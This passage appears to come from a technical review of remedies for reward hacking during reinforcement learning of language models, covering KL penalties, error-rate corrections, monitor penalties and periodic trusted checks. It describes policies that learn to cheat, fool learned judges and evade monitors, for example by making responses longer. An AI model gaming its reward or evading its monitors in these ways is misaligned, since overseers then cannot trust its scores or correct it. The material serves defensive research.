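Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a remedy for exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Repairing the verifier is usually the best first step, because the other remedies leave its mistakes in place.

A KL penalty is easy to add, though it requires running the reference model on every response. It has a poor record against reward hacking and did not prevent the decline in the experiments with learned judges. It also restrains useful changes along with harmful ones. In the multiplication experiments, it stopped training from removing isolated errors. Moya and colleagues point out that this kind of regularization uses no information about correctness, so it cannot guarantee fewer errors.

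For random errors, there is better evidence for limiting the size of each update. In the access-control task with 15% of features misread, the policy fell to 0.083 under an earlier version of the training code that did not limit gradient size, and ended at 0.678 with a limit. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study used a KL penalty but did not clip the probability ratio. Restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.

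### Corrections for known error rates

If the verifier's errors depend only on whether a response is right, a developer can correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* gives two formulas. The first replaces each reward r with

(r − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)

where ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the false positive and false negative rates. With rates of 10% and 20%, a reward of 1 becomes 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.14. A right response then earns 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, or 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.

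The second formula needs only the false negative rate. It weights the update from each accepted response by ρ⁻ and from each rejected one by ρ⁻ − 1, or 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. The weights average zero for right responses and −0.7 for wrong ones, so training works entirely by making wrong responses less likely. Both corrections have to come after GRPO normalizes the rewards, because normalization would otherwise cancel them.

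Developers can estimate that rate with a small language model, as described earlier. The table compares this method with two simpler ways of using the same model, by average score on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Policy | Rule alone | Model as the judge | Model can overturn rejections | Model only estimates the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
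| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The correction gained 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule alone, slightly less than the top of the range that Gupta and Joshi report. Letting the same model overturn individual rejections made three of the four policies worse. The correction may have worked better because it uses the model only to estimate an average rate, so a policy cannot earn an undeserved reward by fooling the model.

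The second correction also still works with a poor estimate of the error rate, while the first gets worse if the estimate is too high. In a test where the false negative rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, the policy trained without correction averaged 17.6, down from 20.3 before training. With the two corrections, it averaged 31.2 and 31.9.

Corrections fail when wrong labels repeat the policy's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhu and Kang in which the answer key contained the model's own wrong answers. The second correction did not help, even when it used the true error rates. When the key lists the policy's usual mistake as the answer to a question, the checker always accepts that mistake and rejects the right answer, so we can't tell what the policy learns on that question from an average error rate over all questions. Only rechecking the labels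 solved the problem.

### Penalizing flagged responses

A developer who knows what the exploit looks like can train or prompt a monitor to flag it. *Steering RL Training* compares penalties, which subtract from the reward of flagged responses, with screening, which leaves those responses out of the update. With a monitor that made no mistakes, penalties reduced cheating to about 0% and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Both resulting models also solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole.

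Imperfect monitors worked less reliably. When the flags were right 90% of the time, the model still learned to cheat in one of three penalty runs. A probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state, was right only 80% of the time in the penalty runs, yet no model trained with that penalty learned to cheat. A language model judge was right about half the time but caught 85% to 95% of the cheating. Penalties based on the judge gave some protection, but two of three screening runs failed. Both methods hurt programming ability. These comparisons are rough because each method had only three runs.

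The size of the penalty matters too. Suppose that a cheat earns R, the monitor catches a share c of cheats, and each one caught loses P. A cheat then earns R − cP on average, and it pays less than a failed honest attempt only if

P > R / c

To cancel the expected gain from cheating, the penalty must exceed 1.11 times the reward if the monitor catches 90% of cheats, and twice the reward if it catches half. The experiments used a penalty equal to the reward, which may be why one run with the 90% monitor failed. A larger penalty would also reduce the reward for an honest solution by more whenever the monitor flags one.

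A policy may learn to evade the monitor. In runs where cheating spread, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points from the first ten steps to the last ten. The judge was worse at checking long responses, and in one run the policy's responses became unusually long.

Simpler penalties can target a known format problem. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) penalizes a policy for answering medical questions without reasoning first or for putting its reasoning in the wrong place. It reports less reward hacking with good accuracy. One penalty applies to text similar to stock phrases such as "the correct answer is", so a policy might avoid it by using other words.

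A developer can try to correct the judge itself by retraining it on responses that fooled it, but new texts still fooled the retrained judges described earlier. The developer therefore has to repeat the search and the retraining as the policy changes, with new labels each time. DeepSeek wanted to avoid spending resources on this when it trained R1.

### A trusted check every few steps

Developers can replace the usual verifier with a trusted check at regular intervals without knowing what the exploit is. But in the arithmetic experiments, the trusted check had to run every 2 steps to prevent a collapse, while every 10 steps was enough to keep training from levelling off early.

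Checking more often adds a lot of marking. Egashira and colleagues trained for 500 steps with 256 responses in each, so a trusted check every 10 steps meant marking 12,800 responses, and one every 2 steps meant marking 64,000. In a run the size of R1-Zero's, the figures would be about 530,000 and 2.7 million.

The exploit usually remained, because the policy learned to include the rewarded phrase in every response while also doing the arithmetic correctly. The flawed checker then gave every response the same reward, so the policy learned only from the steps that used the trusted check. Fixing the checker once the exploit is known would let the policy learn from every step again.

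### Symptoms and first remedies

| Symptom | Likely source | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises while the trusted score falls | The policy exploits a false positive | Stop, read newly rewarded responses, repair the verifier and restart from an earlier checkpoint |
| Reward is near its maximum and most groups have equal rewards | The check is too easy or tests too little | Use harder prompts or a reward that tests more of the response |
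| Trusted score is well above the reward | The verifier rejects correct answers | Fix the answer parser, then correct for the false negative rate |
| Trusted score falls on questions with doubtful labels | The answer key repeats the model's mistakes | Check the labels again |
| Rubric score rises but readers prefer the old responses | The rubric omits errors or padding | Add criteria for both |
| Responses grow longer without becoming more accurate | The reward or the loss favours length | Check how the loss averages over tokens, then scale down the reward for long responses |
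| Responses suddenly become very short | The judge accepts empty answers, or each extra step can lower the score | Reject empty answers before judging, and check how step scores are combined |
| Languages mix or the reasoning becomes hard to read | The reward ignores how the text is written | Add a language reward and have people read samples |
| The policy stops saying "I don't know" | A guess can earn a reward and an abstention cannot | Give abstentions a partial reward |
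| A monitor flags fewer responses while the reward keeps rising | The policy may be evading the monitor | Measure the monitor again on recent responses |
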